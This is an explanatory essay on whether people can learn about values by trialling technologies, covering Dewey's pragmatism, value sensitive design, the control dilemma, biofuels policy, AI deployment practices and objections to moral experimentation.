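# Learning about human values by experimenting with technology

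## Why designers cannot settle all the relevant values beforehand

Engineers and designers usually try to decide early which values a new technology should serve. Values here are shared standards for judging things good or bad, such as privacy, fairness or safety. Some philosophers of technology hold that nobody can settle all the relevant values before a technology is used. They think people learn part of what matters by trying the technology on a limited scale, watching what happens, and then revising the design and sometimes the values. This view draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated moral principles as hypotheses, and its defenders now apply it to artificial intelligence.

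Ecover, a company with a green image, used oil from genetically engineered algae in a cleaning product and believed in the oil's potential as a sustainable ingredient. Environmentalists then raised the concern that small farmers might lose out if industry took up algae oil on a large scale. *Algae oil on trial* (Asveld and Stemerding, 2016) examines the debate. An account from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, calls it a textbook case of clashing perspectives, since nobody disputed the facts. Ecover stopped using the oil while still believing in it, so nobody will now find out whether the farmers would have suffered.

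### What people can learn from a trial

A technology trial is a limited use of a technology with real people to find out its effects before wider use. People can learn from a trial what the technology does, how to organise its use, and which values matter or what they mean. Asveld (2016), in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, develops this three-part division using the European Union's policy on biofuels, which are transport fuels made from plants. *Society as a laboratory to experiment with new technologies* (2017) divides the challenges of any new technology in almost the same way.

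Most obviously, designers cannot foresee all of a technology's effects. In 2003 the European Commission made it compulsory to blend biofuels into fossil fuels, and policymakers assumed that this would cut greenhouse gas emissions. Critics pointed to indirect land use change. If farmers switch a field from food to fuel crops, somebody elsewhere may clear forest to grow the missing food. The felled trees may release enough carbon to make the biofuel worse for the climate than the fossil fuel it replaces. Firm evidence of this came only once biofuels were widely used, and some in the industry continued to dispute it.

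Organisation means the rules, subsidies and standards around a technology. A later directive required member states to get 10 percent of their transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. Fuels counted only if they cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 35 percent compared with fossil fuels. Many organisations found this too lax and wrote their own standards, some of which ruled out edible crops.

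Measuring carbon could not have ended the dispute over values. Protesters objected to turning food into fuel while people went hungry. Governments wanted to secure farmers' incomes, a value they seldom stated but which, Asveld argues, shaped the policy. Even people who agreed on sustainability disagreed about whether a very large plantation, or one controlled by a multinational, could count as sustainable. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* defines moral learning to include learning how a value works out in practice, how differently people interpret it, and how the balance between values may shift when a technology arrives.

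Learning about values may be hard to achieve. *Stimulating learning through policy experimentation* measured the learning experiences of 173 participants in 18 Dutch policy experiments between 1997 and 2016. Participants reported that they had gained knowledge and learned about one another, but that they had learned less about norms. Self-reports from policy experiments are indirect evidence about technology trials, but they are a reason not to assume that people who learn about effects will also learn about values.

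### The control dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge explained why waiting until a technology's effects are clear and then fixing it tends to fail. Writers on technology call this problem the control dilemma. At the start, few people use a technology and its makers can still change it cheaply, but hardly anyone knows yet what it will do or what needs changing. As use spreads, people learn more about its effects, but factories, subsidies, jobs and habits also form around it. By the time the trouble is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

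*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge on the early half of the problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Wide use reveals the need for change but also makes change harder, only partly because of the expense. Users have grown accustomed to the technology and built social practices around it, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out, and they will resist losing them.

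Biofuels went through every stage of this process. As evidence mounted against fuels made from edible crops, the European Commission proposed capping their share at 5 percent. Member states and producers resisted, the proposed cap rose to 7 percent, and indirect land use change was dropped from the emissions accounts. Only four member states had supported counting it. An industry representative argued that stricter rules would be unfair to those who had already invested.

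Asveld reports that Collingridge saw two ways out of the dilemma. People can learn more at an early stage, or they can keep more control over a technology as it develops. Most work since then has focused on the first.

### Anticipation

Anticipation means working out a technology's likely effects, and the values at stake, before it is introduced. Futures researchers have long done this, mostly with qualitative methods, as *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) notes. One of these is the Delphi survey, in which researchers look for consensus among experts about what is coming. For values, the most developed method is probably value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s.

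A team that follows value sensitive design carries out three investigations:

- In the conceptual investigation, the team works out who has a stake in the technology, which values it touches and what those values mean.
- In the empirical investigation, the team finds out from the people concerned what they care about and how they behave, for instance through interviews and observation.
- In the technical investigation, the team examines which features of a design support or hinder each value, and turns the values into requirements.

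The people with a stake in a technology include indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but never use it. Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD* describes the investigations as iterative, so a finding in one can send the team back to another, and it commits practitioners to "progress (not perfection)". It would therefore be unfair to describe the method as a list of values that a team draws up once.

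Designers still work mostly from values down to requirements, though, and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* finds a persistent weakness in that step. A team designing software for pricing insurance will readily list fairness as a value, but listing it does not settle whether fairness means that each customer pays according to risk or that nobody pays extra for a risk they cannot control.

Value sensitive design also starts from values that people already hold, and technology can change those values. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, distinguishes hard impacts, such as measurable damage to health, from soft impacts on people's norms, relationships and aspirations. In Swierstra's account of the soft impact on morality, a technology unsettles a settled moral routine, people start to argue about what is right, and a new routine may take its place. When the contraceptive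 pill reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would loosen sexual morals. Sexual morality did change, but Swierstra supposes that most readers would not call the change corruption.

This is an instance of value change, a lasting change in what a value means, how much it counts, or which values people recognise. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) collects other claimed instances. Mechanical ventilators and transplant medicine led doctors to develop the notion of brain death and altered norms for treating the dying. Researchers in Ethiopia linked children's use of laptops to a shift towards gender equality.

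Some ethicists therefore write scenarios of moral change, trying to imagine how values might shift before the technology exists. The public can take part too. *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design* describes a plan for people to deliberate, in person and online, about changes up to 25 years ahead in three areas: enhancement technologies for teenagers, preventive treatment for adults at genetic risk, and old age in a high-tech world. This approach allows for surprises in values as well as in effects, without exposing anyone to harm from the technology.

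Even so, foresight has limits. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Ibo van de Poel (2023) distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Developers may be careless, they may lack knowledge that no reasonable effort would have given them, or the outcome may still be open because it depends on choices that other people have yet to make. Better anticipation can prevent carelessness but helps much less with the other two. For example, the contraceptive pill's effect on sexual morality depended on what a great many people went on to do with it, so in 1960 there was not yet a fact about that effect for anyone to discover.

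Trying to anticipate a technology's effects can also draw attention to thrilling but unlikely futures. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) gives the example of "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Worrying about this can distract people from duller but likelier problems with nanotechnology.

The biofuels case is hard to blame entirely on poor foresight. Environmental organisations suspected indirect land use change early on, but the evidence was inconclusive, so politicians could pick whichever findings suited them. Firmer evidence came once biofuels were widely used, and by then vested interests were in place.

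### Introducing a technology step by step

The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects, and use the findings to correct both the technology and the way society adopts it. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes (2015) argues for treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment because people who run an experiment have to watch it closely to learn anything, and need to be able to stop it.

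The idea is older than its use for technology, and van de Poel traces it through several fields. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers try a change in a limited part of society and learn from their errors instead of remaking everything at once. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist, reached a similar conclusion. He argued that planners cannot take in enough information to plan comprehensively, so they do better to "muddle through" in small steps, correcting as they go. Collingridge later applied this incremental approach to technology and blamed several costly technical failures on its absence.

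Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger brought the word "experiment" into engineering ethics with their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), which describes engineering as a form of social experimentation because engineers put things into the world without knowing all that will follow. They argued that if the public are in effect research subjects, engineers need something like the informed consent that doctors need. In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer described society as a laboratory for "real-world experiments" with risks that nobody can predict. Between 2011 and 2016 a Dutch research programme, 4TU.Ethics' *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, applied the idea to nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear technology. Its researchers noticed that supporters and opponents of a technology both tend to assume that society decides once whether to let it in. They proposed treating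 the introduction as an ongoing experiment.

Asveld concedes in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* that small steps have a drawback, because some effects and conflicts over values appear only at scale. If producers had made biofuels only in small amounts, researchers could hardly have measured indirect land use change, and the conflict between farming and environmental interests might never have become apparent. Asveld proposes expanding the use of a technology in stages and learning at each one. This helps, but each expansion also adds people who would lose out if the technology were halted, so the control dilemma returns in a milder form.

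Designers can both anticipate values and experiment. Van de Poel recommends that they foresee changes in values as far as possible and also build technologies that people can adjust when foresight fails. The disagreement is about how much designers can rely on foresight.

### How loose the word "experiment" is

Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States ran the Income Maintenance Experiments as randomised trials as far as possible, with a control group to show what the policy had changed. At the other extreme, Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) calls the launch of the iPhone an experiment. An ordinary product launch has no control group, and often nobody is responsible for learning from it.

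Van de Poel calls a technology experimental as long as people have little experience of operating it. A bridge of a known design does not count as experimental by this definition, though a university textbook, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, counts even a new bridge as experimental to some degree. The line is hard to draw. Operators have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, for example, but that is very little experience for judging the storage of waste for up to 10,000 years.

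Here, a social experiment with technology means any introduction into society of a technology whose effects are not yet known, whether or not anyone planned it as an experiment. A technology trial is narrower, because somebody intends to learn from it. An unplanned experiment can do as much harm as a planned one without anyone learning from it. Turning an unplanned experiment into a trial requires conditions on both how people learn and whom they expose to risk. Even then, the comparison with science is loose. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, report Kroes's argument that control, in its usual scientific sense, loses its meaning when researchers study a whole system of people and machines.

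From 1972 to 1995, the United States formally assessed technologies before they were introduced. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, nobody has formally tested an institutional form of the alternative, which is to monitor a technology continuously as a social experiment. The case for this alternative rests on argument and on particular episodes such as biofuels.

### The view applied to AI

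AI strengthens the argument for learning about values while a technology is in use. Van de Poel reasons that AI systems can adapt their behaviour to their surroundings, so their properties depend on how they develop after the design is finished. He concludes that designing them for human values is necessary but not enough, and that people must be able to correct them later. This reasoning fits systems that keep learning in use better than a chatbot whose developer fixes the model before release. But the models behind a chatbot also change, as do the ways people use it.

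In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the weakness of laboratory tests. Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A benchmark may cover only the abilities its makers already know about. Some benchmarks are presented as measures of fairness or safety without a clear definition of either term. No benchmark can measure social consequences such as job losses, which occur outside the model.

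Several current practices fit the experimental answer to varying degrees. In preference training, developers adjust an AI model to produce answers that people rate more highly. The raters judge each answer on the spot and mostly do not see its consequences. In staged release, developers make a system available to more people in steps and change it between steps, which is close to Popper's advice. Some developers invite members of the public to help write the rules for a chatbot. These participants say what they value, but they may have little experience of the system.

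Systems can also be tested where people use them. Mollen describes how New York City's public schools tried language models for planning lessons, how the British education department tried ChatGPT for comparing training plans, and how the US defence department tested five models for finding internal information and planning responses to conflicts. These tests mainly checked whether the software could do the tasks. Mollen expects such tests to reveal moral consequences as well, such as whether a system meets particular ethical requirements in use, but that only checks the system against values someone has already identified. Correction is limited here too, because a school or ministry that only pays for access to a model cannot alter the model, though it can change how its staff use the system or stop using it.

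## Can experience with a technology show what is valuable?

Checking a chatbot against a list of requirements cannot reveal that the list omits something important or that one of the requirements is a mistake. A trial could reveal this only if its results were evidence for or against the values themselves. Many philosophers doubt that they can be, because a trial shows what a technology does, and whether those effects are good seems to be a separate question that observation cannot answer.

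John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people learn what is valuable partly by acting and then seeing how they value the results. He watched the United States turn from a farming country into an industrial one and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, believed that its inherited morality suited conditions that no longer existed. He thought philosophers were little help because they kept looking for a single fixed principle. Dewey instead wanted a method for improving value judgements, modelled on experiment.

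### Liking, judging and general values

Dewey used "value" for several things, which makes him hard to follow. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina have rebuilt his account by separating three of these things.

People like some things and dislike others before they think about them. Dewey held that there is nothing to argue about at this stage, because such reactions simply occur. But the fact that something is desired, he wrote in 1929, "only raises the question of its desirability; it does not settle it". For example, someone who enjoys ice cream and then notices that it gives her a stomach ache has a reason to ask whether she ought to keep eating it.

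Experience with a technology can show what is valuable when people inquire into it and then make a judgement. For example, an ice-cream eater finds out that lactose is causing her symptoms, compares pills with lactose-free ice cream, tries the ice cream and comes to prefer it. She can also explain why her preference changed. Dewey counted acting on a judgement as part of making it, so he could say that judgements bring new values into existence.

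General values are abstract standards such as privacy, health or justice. People form them over time, as similar situations recur and they remember what served them well. Van de Poel and Kudina reserve the word "value" for these standards, which they define as evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experience and that a society shares to some extent. On this account, a general value is a hypothesis. People apply it to a new situation because it helped in earlier ones, and they find out whether it helps again.

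Dewey treats a value judgement as a testable prediction that an action would have certain consequences and that people would value them. The prediction can fail because the consequences don't follow, which is an ordinary factual mistake, or because they do follow but turn out not to be worth having. Only the second kind of failure could teach people about values.

### An inquiry, step by step

Dewey thought that inquiry follows the same pattern in ethics as in science. The COVID-19 apps that warned people they had been near an infected person can illustrate this pattern, with an invented ending.

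1. People find themselves in an unsettled situation. Some feel uneasy about carrying the app but cannot say what is wrong. Dewey called such a situation "indeterminate" and did not yet call it a problem, because people who have a problem can already state it.
2. They turn the unease into a stated problem by trying out the values they have. Privacy directs their attention to a central database from which the authorities could see who had met whom. Fairness would have directed it to people without smartphones, who get no warning.
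3. They look for a solution, and the same value suggests one: store the records on each phone and let the phones detect one another by Bluetooth. They can compare designs in imagination before anyone builds them.
4. They carry the solution out. A proposal on paper does not complete an inquiry, since only a solution in use can fail.
5. They judge whether the situation is settled, and revise. Suppose that the records stay on the phones but employers start asking staff to show the app's result at the door. The unease persists although there is no central database. People have then learned that they understood privacy too narrowly, and they will bring a wider understanding of it to the next app.

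When a solution fails, people may have to revise their statement of the problem as well as the solution. A doctor whose treatment does not work may reconsider the diagnosis before trying another drug. People also try what earlier experience gives them reason to expect will work, so the process is more than blind trial and error.

### Three kinds of change

Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three kinds of change in values and illustrate them with an example. Jane, who is very hungry, has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob at lunch. She immediately wants all four, but she also values justice, and the tension makes her stop and think. She concludes that Bob is less hungry, that one slice would satisfy her if she were in his place, and that she may take three.

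This is value dynamism, in which people reinterpret a value for a particular case without changing the value itself. The conclusion suits Jane, and van de Poel and Kudina say she would do better to involve Bob than to decide alone.

If Jane and many others keep finding that dividing bread and other things according to need works better than dividing them equally, the general understanding of justice may change, a process called value adaptation. People may still use the older understanding alongside the new one.

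In value emergence, people come to recognise a new value rather than a modified version of an older one. Van de Poel and Kudina imagine a society without any idea of sharing. Whoever has food keeps it, and the others get angry. Since luck changes, most people have food at some times and lack it at others. Some try sharing, which at first is only a local remedy that van de Poel and Kudina call a proto-value. It becomes a general value if people in other situations find that it helps them too.

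Real cases are harder to classify. Van de Poel and Kudina treat the right to be forgotten, which gained legal force in Europe in 2014, as adaptation. Old information stayed online, people lost jobs over old photographs or sentences served long ago, and after many separate disputes the public came to put more weight on forgetting. But a 1974 British law already allowed some offenders' convictions to be disregarded, so the change could also be seen as an old value applied to a new case. Their example of emergence is sustainability. The term dates from 1713, when it concerned German forests, but sustainability became a worldwide concern only in the late twentieth century, especially after a 1987 United Nations report. How new the value seems depends on how much weight one gives to its earlier use in forestry.

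The boundary between dynamism and the other two matters more for trials. Value change, as defined earlier, is lasting, and a reinterpretation confined to one case does not count. A single trial can show how its participants reinterpret privacy for one device, but not that the new interpretation will carry over, because that takes many inquiries by different people. Even a large shift may be temporary. Research cited by van de Poel and Kudina suggests that health and safety became more important relative to privacy and economic welfare early in the pandemic, but that this shift later partly reversed.

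### The designers' version

In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) brought Dewey's idea to designers. Writers on design had long agreed that products are not neutral, but JafariNaimi and colleagues found no settled view of how values get into them. Some writers pointed to a product's consequences, some to its makers' intentions and others to its users' preferences.

*Values as Hypotheses* mainly argues against an assumption that researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, tend to make, which is that designers must first understand values better and can then apply them. It argues that the same value may be worth serving in one part of a design and not in another, and that no amount of prior study will settle which. JafariNaimi and colleagues would have designers ask what about a situation calls for action, and what action it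 calls for. Values help answer both questions, and designers find out how good that help was when they act on it.

In the insurance software example, a team following the two steps would settle what fairness means and then write the pricing rule. A team following JafariNaimi and colleagues would start from what customers find wrong with current prices, try a rule, and learn from the result which idea of fairness had helped. Teams using value sensitive design also go back and revise their work, so the approaches differ in degree. Under the newer proposal, however, a team may have to give up its understanding of the value, not only a requirement derived from it.

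The editors of the journal *Design Issues* summarised the view as holding that values remain hypothetical until designers confirm them through action. "Confirm" is a strong word, because a product can sell well and please its designers for reasons unrelated to whether they were right about fairness.

### Mill's life as a test

The clearest worked example of someone testing a value comes from the life of the English philosopher John Stuart Mill and involves no technology. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society should leave room for "experiments in living" so that people can find out which ways of life are worth adopting. *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats Mill's own life as such an experiment.

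James Mill brought up his son, John Stuart Mill, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, this tradition judged actions and institutions by their effects on human happiness. Bentham saw happiness as a quantity of pleasure, and thought one source of pleasure was as good as another if it yielded the same amount. The younger Mill's education was meant to make him take pleasure in the general good. In 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he worked for came about at once. According to his *Autobiography*, he realised he would not, and fell into a long depression.

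Bentham's theory did little to help Mill understand what had happened or recover. Poetry helped, especially Wordsworth's, as did cultivating the feelings his education had neglected. Mill later held that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. Anderson reads these higher pleasures as more than pleasant sensations, since people who enjoy them recognise something excellent, such as beauty, dignity or nobility. Anderson concludes that purely quantitative hedonism failed the test because someone who lived by it could not sustain the feelings that make a life go well. The richer view helped Mill understand himself and get through the crisis.

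Mill's experience tests a value because Bentham's view of the good implied something about what would satisfy a person who lived by it, and Mill did live by it. The evidence is weak, since it concerns one man with a very unusual childhood, and Mill himself allowed that his nerves may have been in a dull state. Bentham lived by the same theory into his eighties without a similar collapse. Mill also continued to believe that happiness is what finally matters. He changed his mind about what it consists of, and a Benthamite could reply that Wordsworth merely gave him more pleasure.

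### A weaker claim and a stronger one

People who say that we learn about values from trials may mean two things. The weaker claim is that trials inform value judgements. Participants learn facts, notice considerations that nobody had thought of, and discover how they react, but something else, such as a moral principle, justifies their eventual judgement. The stronger claim is that the outcome of a trial can itself help to justify a value judgement or count against it, much as an observation can support or undermine a scientific hypothesis.

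Philosophers of science similarly distinguish discovering an idea from justifying it. In *Ethics in Technological Culture*, Keulartz, Schermer and colleagues (2004) observe that traditional ethics emphasizes only justification, while pragmatists such as Dewey care just as much about discovery. They offer their approach as a complement to other kinds of applied ethics. They are also fallibilists, who think any conviction may need revising, so even under the stronger claim, justification is only provisional.

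Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, give an example of learning that is not about facts. (This is Rio Popper, not Karl Popper.) Your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You normally lie when asked this, but this time you tell the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes out of the dress, exactly as you predicted. You may still conclude that you should tell the truth more often. Your moral view has then changed even though no fact surprised you. The objections below dispute whether it changed for a good reason.

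### From what happened to what ought to happen

The bioethicist John Arras thought Dewey's experimental ethics was interesting but misguided. If a moral view is a prediction that certain results will follow when people live by it, an experiment can show that the results do follow, but not that anyone should want them. People who act on different values will get different kinds of society, and each group's prediction may come true.

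Rydenfelt (2023), in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, calls this the standard objection and illustrates it with puberty blockers, drugs that some doctors prescribe to young transgender people to delay the physical changes of puberty. Researchers can observe that these changes do not occur in patients who take the drugs, but that does not settle whether doctors ought to prescribe them. Similarly, measuring the carbon that biofuels saved did not settle how much hunger was acceptable for each tonne saved.

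Dewey argued that results test ends as well as means. People often get what they wanted and find that it was not worth wanting, or not worth what it took to get it, and Dewey thought it common sense that they can change their desires on that basis. Rydenfelt accepts this but points out that, although an observer can see whether an end was achieved, it is less obvious what observation would show that the end was desirable.

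To fill this gap, Rydenfelt argues that feelings can serve as evidence about ends, drawing on Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. A feeling can be a response to something in the world, and it can fit its object well or badly. Someone who watches an act with indignation may go on to judge that the act is wrong. The feeling alone is neither true nor false, but the judgement can be mistaken, so other people can question it and look for further evidence. Feelings are fallible evidence because drink and medication distort them, people feel more for a relative than for a stranger, and many feelings only reflect moral views a person already holds. For the same reason, Rydenfelt would not rely only on the feelings of the patients who want a treatment.

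Critics will say that feelings are too much a product of culture to count as observations. Rydenfelt replies that culture also influences scientific observation, yet physicists have still reached objective results. This comparison is too favourable to ethics, because physicists can check one instrument against another, and nobody has built an instrument that measures how well a feeling fits its object. Rydenfelt admits that judgements based on emotion are currently imprecise but, like Dewey, regards the obstacles as practical.

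The dispute depends on what a value judgement is. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that Dewey thought value judgements could be true or false in a pragmatic sense without there being any special moral facts for them to match. On that view, no value judgement can be better than one that has survived experience and reflection. Dewey himself remarked that wanting something does not settle whether it is desirable, so a critic can ask why wanting it after a trial should settle the matter. Dewey would have agreed that it does not settle the matter permanently, but he denied that there was any better way to test a value judgement.

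This objection does not affect the weaker claim, since even Arras could agree that people judge better when they know the consequences. The stronger claim withstands it only for those who accept considered reactions as evidence, because a technology's effects alone do not justify any conclusion about what is valuable.

### Who decides that a trial succeeded

Judging whether a trial succeeded requires a standard, and any such standard already assumes that something is valuable. Pamental, another pragmatist, suggested that a surgeon can evaluate an operation by how well the patient recovers. Rydenfelt points out that this assumes recovery is the relevant good, which the operation cannot confirm. Similarly, people who use privacy to measure a trial's success can hardly learn from that trial whether privacy matters.

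According to Delft Design for Values (2024), an institute at Delft University of Technology, the people who start a health project decide what counts as healthy, and their idea can conflict with that of the people they want to help. The institute gives the health app Baby+ as an example. Project teams usually identify the problem, write the design brief and evaluate the result, so they can carry a mistaken idea of health through every stage and judge the project a success.

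Dewey's defenders reply that the standard comes from the situation. The people involved found something wrong, and the solution works if it puts that right. They can also revise their aims along the way. The *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* entry describes someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She looks for a way across and finds a log, but it is narrow at one end and she has poor balance. She decides the lake is not worth the risk. Reaching the lake was her standard of success when she started looking, and she dropped it because of what she learned about the means.

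She did rely on her wish not to get hurt. Dewey conceded that every judgement at some point relies on things that people simply hold dear, but he argued that they need not be the same things each time. A man who has always bought cheap, durable suits may decide that style matters more for a job interview, and on another day he may reconsider how much he wants the job. Scientists similarly trust a thermometer while testing a theory and check the thermometer separately. The reasoning is viciously circular only if the value being tested also decides the result.

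Judging fuels only by their emissions, as the biofuels policy did, could never have shown that emissions were the wrong thing to look at. The protests about hunger could show this because the protesters judged the policy by a different standard.

A harder version of the objection is that if success means people stop feeling uneasy, a company could succeed by wearing down its critics until they give up. Pragmatists rule this out by adding other values. Keulartz and colleagues use living together peacefully and cooperating fruitfully as their moral standard, and Dewey wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone. These standards are attractive, but no trial has established them, and testing them would require a further standard.

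So a trial can justify a judgement about one value relative to others that people hold fixed for the time being. The stronger claim is defensible in this limited form, but not if it means that experiments could justify a whole morality without taking any values for granted. The weaker claim needs no such restriction, though what people learn from a trial will depend heavily on whose idea of success its organisers adopted.

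### Getting used to a technology

People often come to approve of a technology after living with it. This may be no more than habit, though defenders of trials would like to treat it as learning. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) imagine a society that urges everyone to be chaste one year, gets the contraceptive pill the next, and promptly celebrates reproductive autonomy. People there adjust to the new way of living and talking as they would after a move from the country to the city. Nickel and colleagues use the story to ask why real changes cause so much more upheaval. The story also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to learn from experience, because everyone in this society comes to approve of the pill without having found anything out.

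Something like this may have happened with attitudes to unplanned pregnancy. Keulartz and colleagues report that the pill made such pregnancies much rarer but that the number of abortions each year did not fall. Before the pill, people considered abortion only when a pregnancy was completely unwanted, but once they were used to planning, they considered it when a pregnancy was merely unplanned. That people's attitudes adapted to the technology does not show whether this shift was good or bad.

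Early discomfort with a technology can be as misleading as later comfort. Dewey thought that people grow attached to their habits and keep them after the reasons for them are gone, so some of the regret and disapproval that greet a new technology only reflect this attachment. A week-long trial may record little more than that, while a trial that runs for years may record resignation. Researchers can measure how users' wishes change, as some have done with social media feeds, but they cannot tell from this measurement alone whether users have learned something or merely grown accustomed to the technology.

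Van de Poel and Kudina answer that technology changes values only indirectly. It creates unsettled situations, and values change through the inquiries that people then undertake. Nickel and colleagues look for signs of such inquiry in history. At some point in a contested change, people become unsure which values apply, and they leave traces of this uncertainty in interviews, oral histories and newspaper debates. The philosopher Robert Baker similarly separates moral revolutions and reforms, which some people deliberately bring about, from moral drift, which nobody deliberately brings about and which should worry anyone who treats approval as evidence of what is valuable.

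The distinction helps, but inquiry does not guarantee improvement. Jane inquired and still got three of the four slices. People who have grown dependent on a device can reason carefully and still reach the conclusion that lets them keep it. Dewey's approach allows a further check, because people can treat the suspicion that a feeling is mere habit as a hypothesis and test it. They can ask whether the feeling persists once they know how they acquired it, or after they have lived with an alternative. This brings them closer to reflective judgement, meaning what a person endorses after experience and thought.

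This is the most damaging objection to the stronger claim. The simple form of that claim, that people who come to approve of something after trying it are therefore right, is false. The claim is more plausible when people still approve after learning what led them to approve, but few trials collect evidence of that. The weaker claim stands. It is useful to know how people are likely to feel about a technology after a year of use, if only as a warning about how much weight to give their later approval.

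### The risk of doing wrong

The remaining objection is that even if people can learn about values by acting, they may do wrong in the process. Popper and Hänni raise it themselves. Someone who does something to find out whether it is wrong can learn much only if they think it reasonably likely to be wrong. They can discover that it was wrong only if it was, so anyone who runs an informative experiment of this kind accepts a real chance of doing wrong. Mill could avoid this difficulty because the experiments in living he defended mainly affected the people who chose them, and he let society prohibit those that harmed others. Technology trials seldom stay within those limits.

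Popper and Hänni accept the cost, which they call a local wrong: an act that would be wrong if one left out the value of what people learn from it. They argue that this value is often large enough to outweigh the wrong, and give a simplified calculation. Someone has 10,000 days to live and thinks it equally likely that eating meat is right and that it is wrong. Each day a coin decides what they eat. On day *T* they can take a class in butchering and cooking a chicken, after which they will know the answer and always act on it. If the right choice is better than the wrong one by 100 units a day, the class is worth

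50 × (10,000 − *T*) units,

because the coin would have made the right choice on half of the remaining days anyway. (Popper and Hänni's draft has 100 in place of 50, which overlooks this.) On day 1,000 the class is worth 450,000 units, and on day 9,000 only 50,000. Moral knowledge is worth more the earlier people get it, and more again if others can learn from the same experiment without repeating it.

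This gives a moral reason for trying technologies early, in addition to the practical reason that they are easier to change then. But the calculation assumes that the class reveals the moral truth with certainty, and the objections about feelings, standards and habit are reasons to expect much less from a real trial. Popper and Hänni acknowledge part of this, noting that if moral intuitions share a bias, we learn little more from ten experiments than from one.

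Even if the calculation is favourable, a critic can say that it is wrong to victimise someone now for the sake of others later. Popper and Hänni reply that a person who refuses to experiment will go on doing harm out of ignorance, so the choice is between doing harm now and doing more of it in future. This reply is weaker from the point of view of those affected than from that of the person acting, because the participants in a trial bear the harm while later users get most of the benefit.

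They also suggest that people can put themselves in unfamiliar situations, for example by taking on new responsibilities, and learn from the moral questions that arise without choosing the worse option on purpose. People can also learn from what others have done. Rydenfelt adds that nobody needs to test a value without real cause to doubt it, that imagining the consequences is often enough to bring out the relevant feelings, and that past generations have already tested many moral views.

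Imagining a hard choice has limits, because a person can stop at any time and faces no consequences for a careless answer. Popper and Hänni cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) in which participants believed they could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. These participants were more willing to give the shock than people who only considered the case in theory. Neither group was necessarily right, but the result suggests that hypothetical judgements do not reliably predict what people will decide when the choice is real.

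Popper and Hänni want society to encourage moral experiments in new fields such as gene editing and AI by punishing honest mistakes more lightly and waiting longer before passing laws. They exclude experiments that could endanger humanity as a whole. Their advice to delay legislation is hard to reconcile with the control dilemma.

This objection is about what people may do, so it does not refute the weaker or the stronger claim, which are both about what people can learn. But neither claim shows that running a trial is permissible, and there is less benefit to weigh against the harm if only the weaker one is true. If a trial only informs a judgement that people must justify on other grounds, and past cases or careful thought could have informed it just as well, its organisers have exposed participants to that harm for almost no benefit.

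## How a trial must be designed if people are to learn from it

In 1993 Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit on roads between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and two years later to 110. The director of the Road Safety Authority called the change an experiment. Doctors wanted it to go through the ethical review that medical experiments need, but the authorities ignored them. More people died on the roads, but nobody had designed the experiment so that people could learn from it. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, points out that it had no study design, no principles for evaluating the result and no point at which anyone would call it off.

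The ministry lacked control, a word with two meanings in this debate. Researchers control an experiment in the first sense if they can isolate the cause of the result, and in the second if they can steer the experiment and stop it when it goes wrong. A trial can have one kind of control without the other. If the ministry had raised the limit on a randomly chosen half of the roads, it could have isolated the effect of the change, but drivers might then have refused to accept a return to 90. If it had raised the limit everywhere and kept the power to lower it overnight, it could have stopped the trial, but it would never have known how many of the deaths were due to speed.

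### Isolating a cause

Hansson calls an experiment directly action-guiding if its outcome is something people want to achieve and its means are something they could also use outside the experiment. A trial of a painkiller qualifies, because patients want less pain and doctors could prescribe the drug. An epistemic experiment is meant to show how the world works, and its outcome may be of no use to anybody. Particle physicists, for example, make particles collide only to observe what happens.

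Farmers and craftspeople ran action-guiding experiments long before there were scientists. The Mende people of Sierra Leone have a word, *hungoo*, for trials such as planting two kinds of seed in adjacent rows and comparing the yields. Such experiments test whether doing X brings about Y by doing X and observing what happens. If Y might have happened anyway, the experimenter does X in some cases but not in similar ones, and compares the results. Hansson considers this kind of evidence unusually strong because it depends so little on theory. If a competent trial shows that a drug does not work, earlier reasons for expecting it to work no longer matter.

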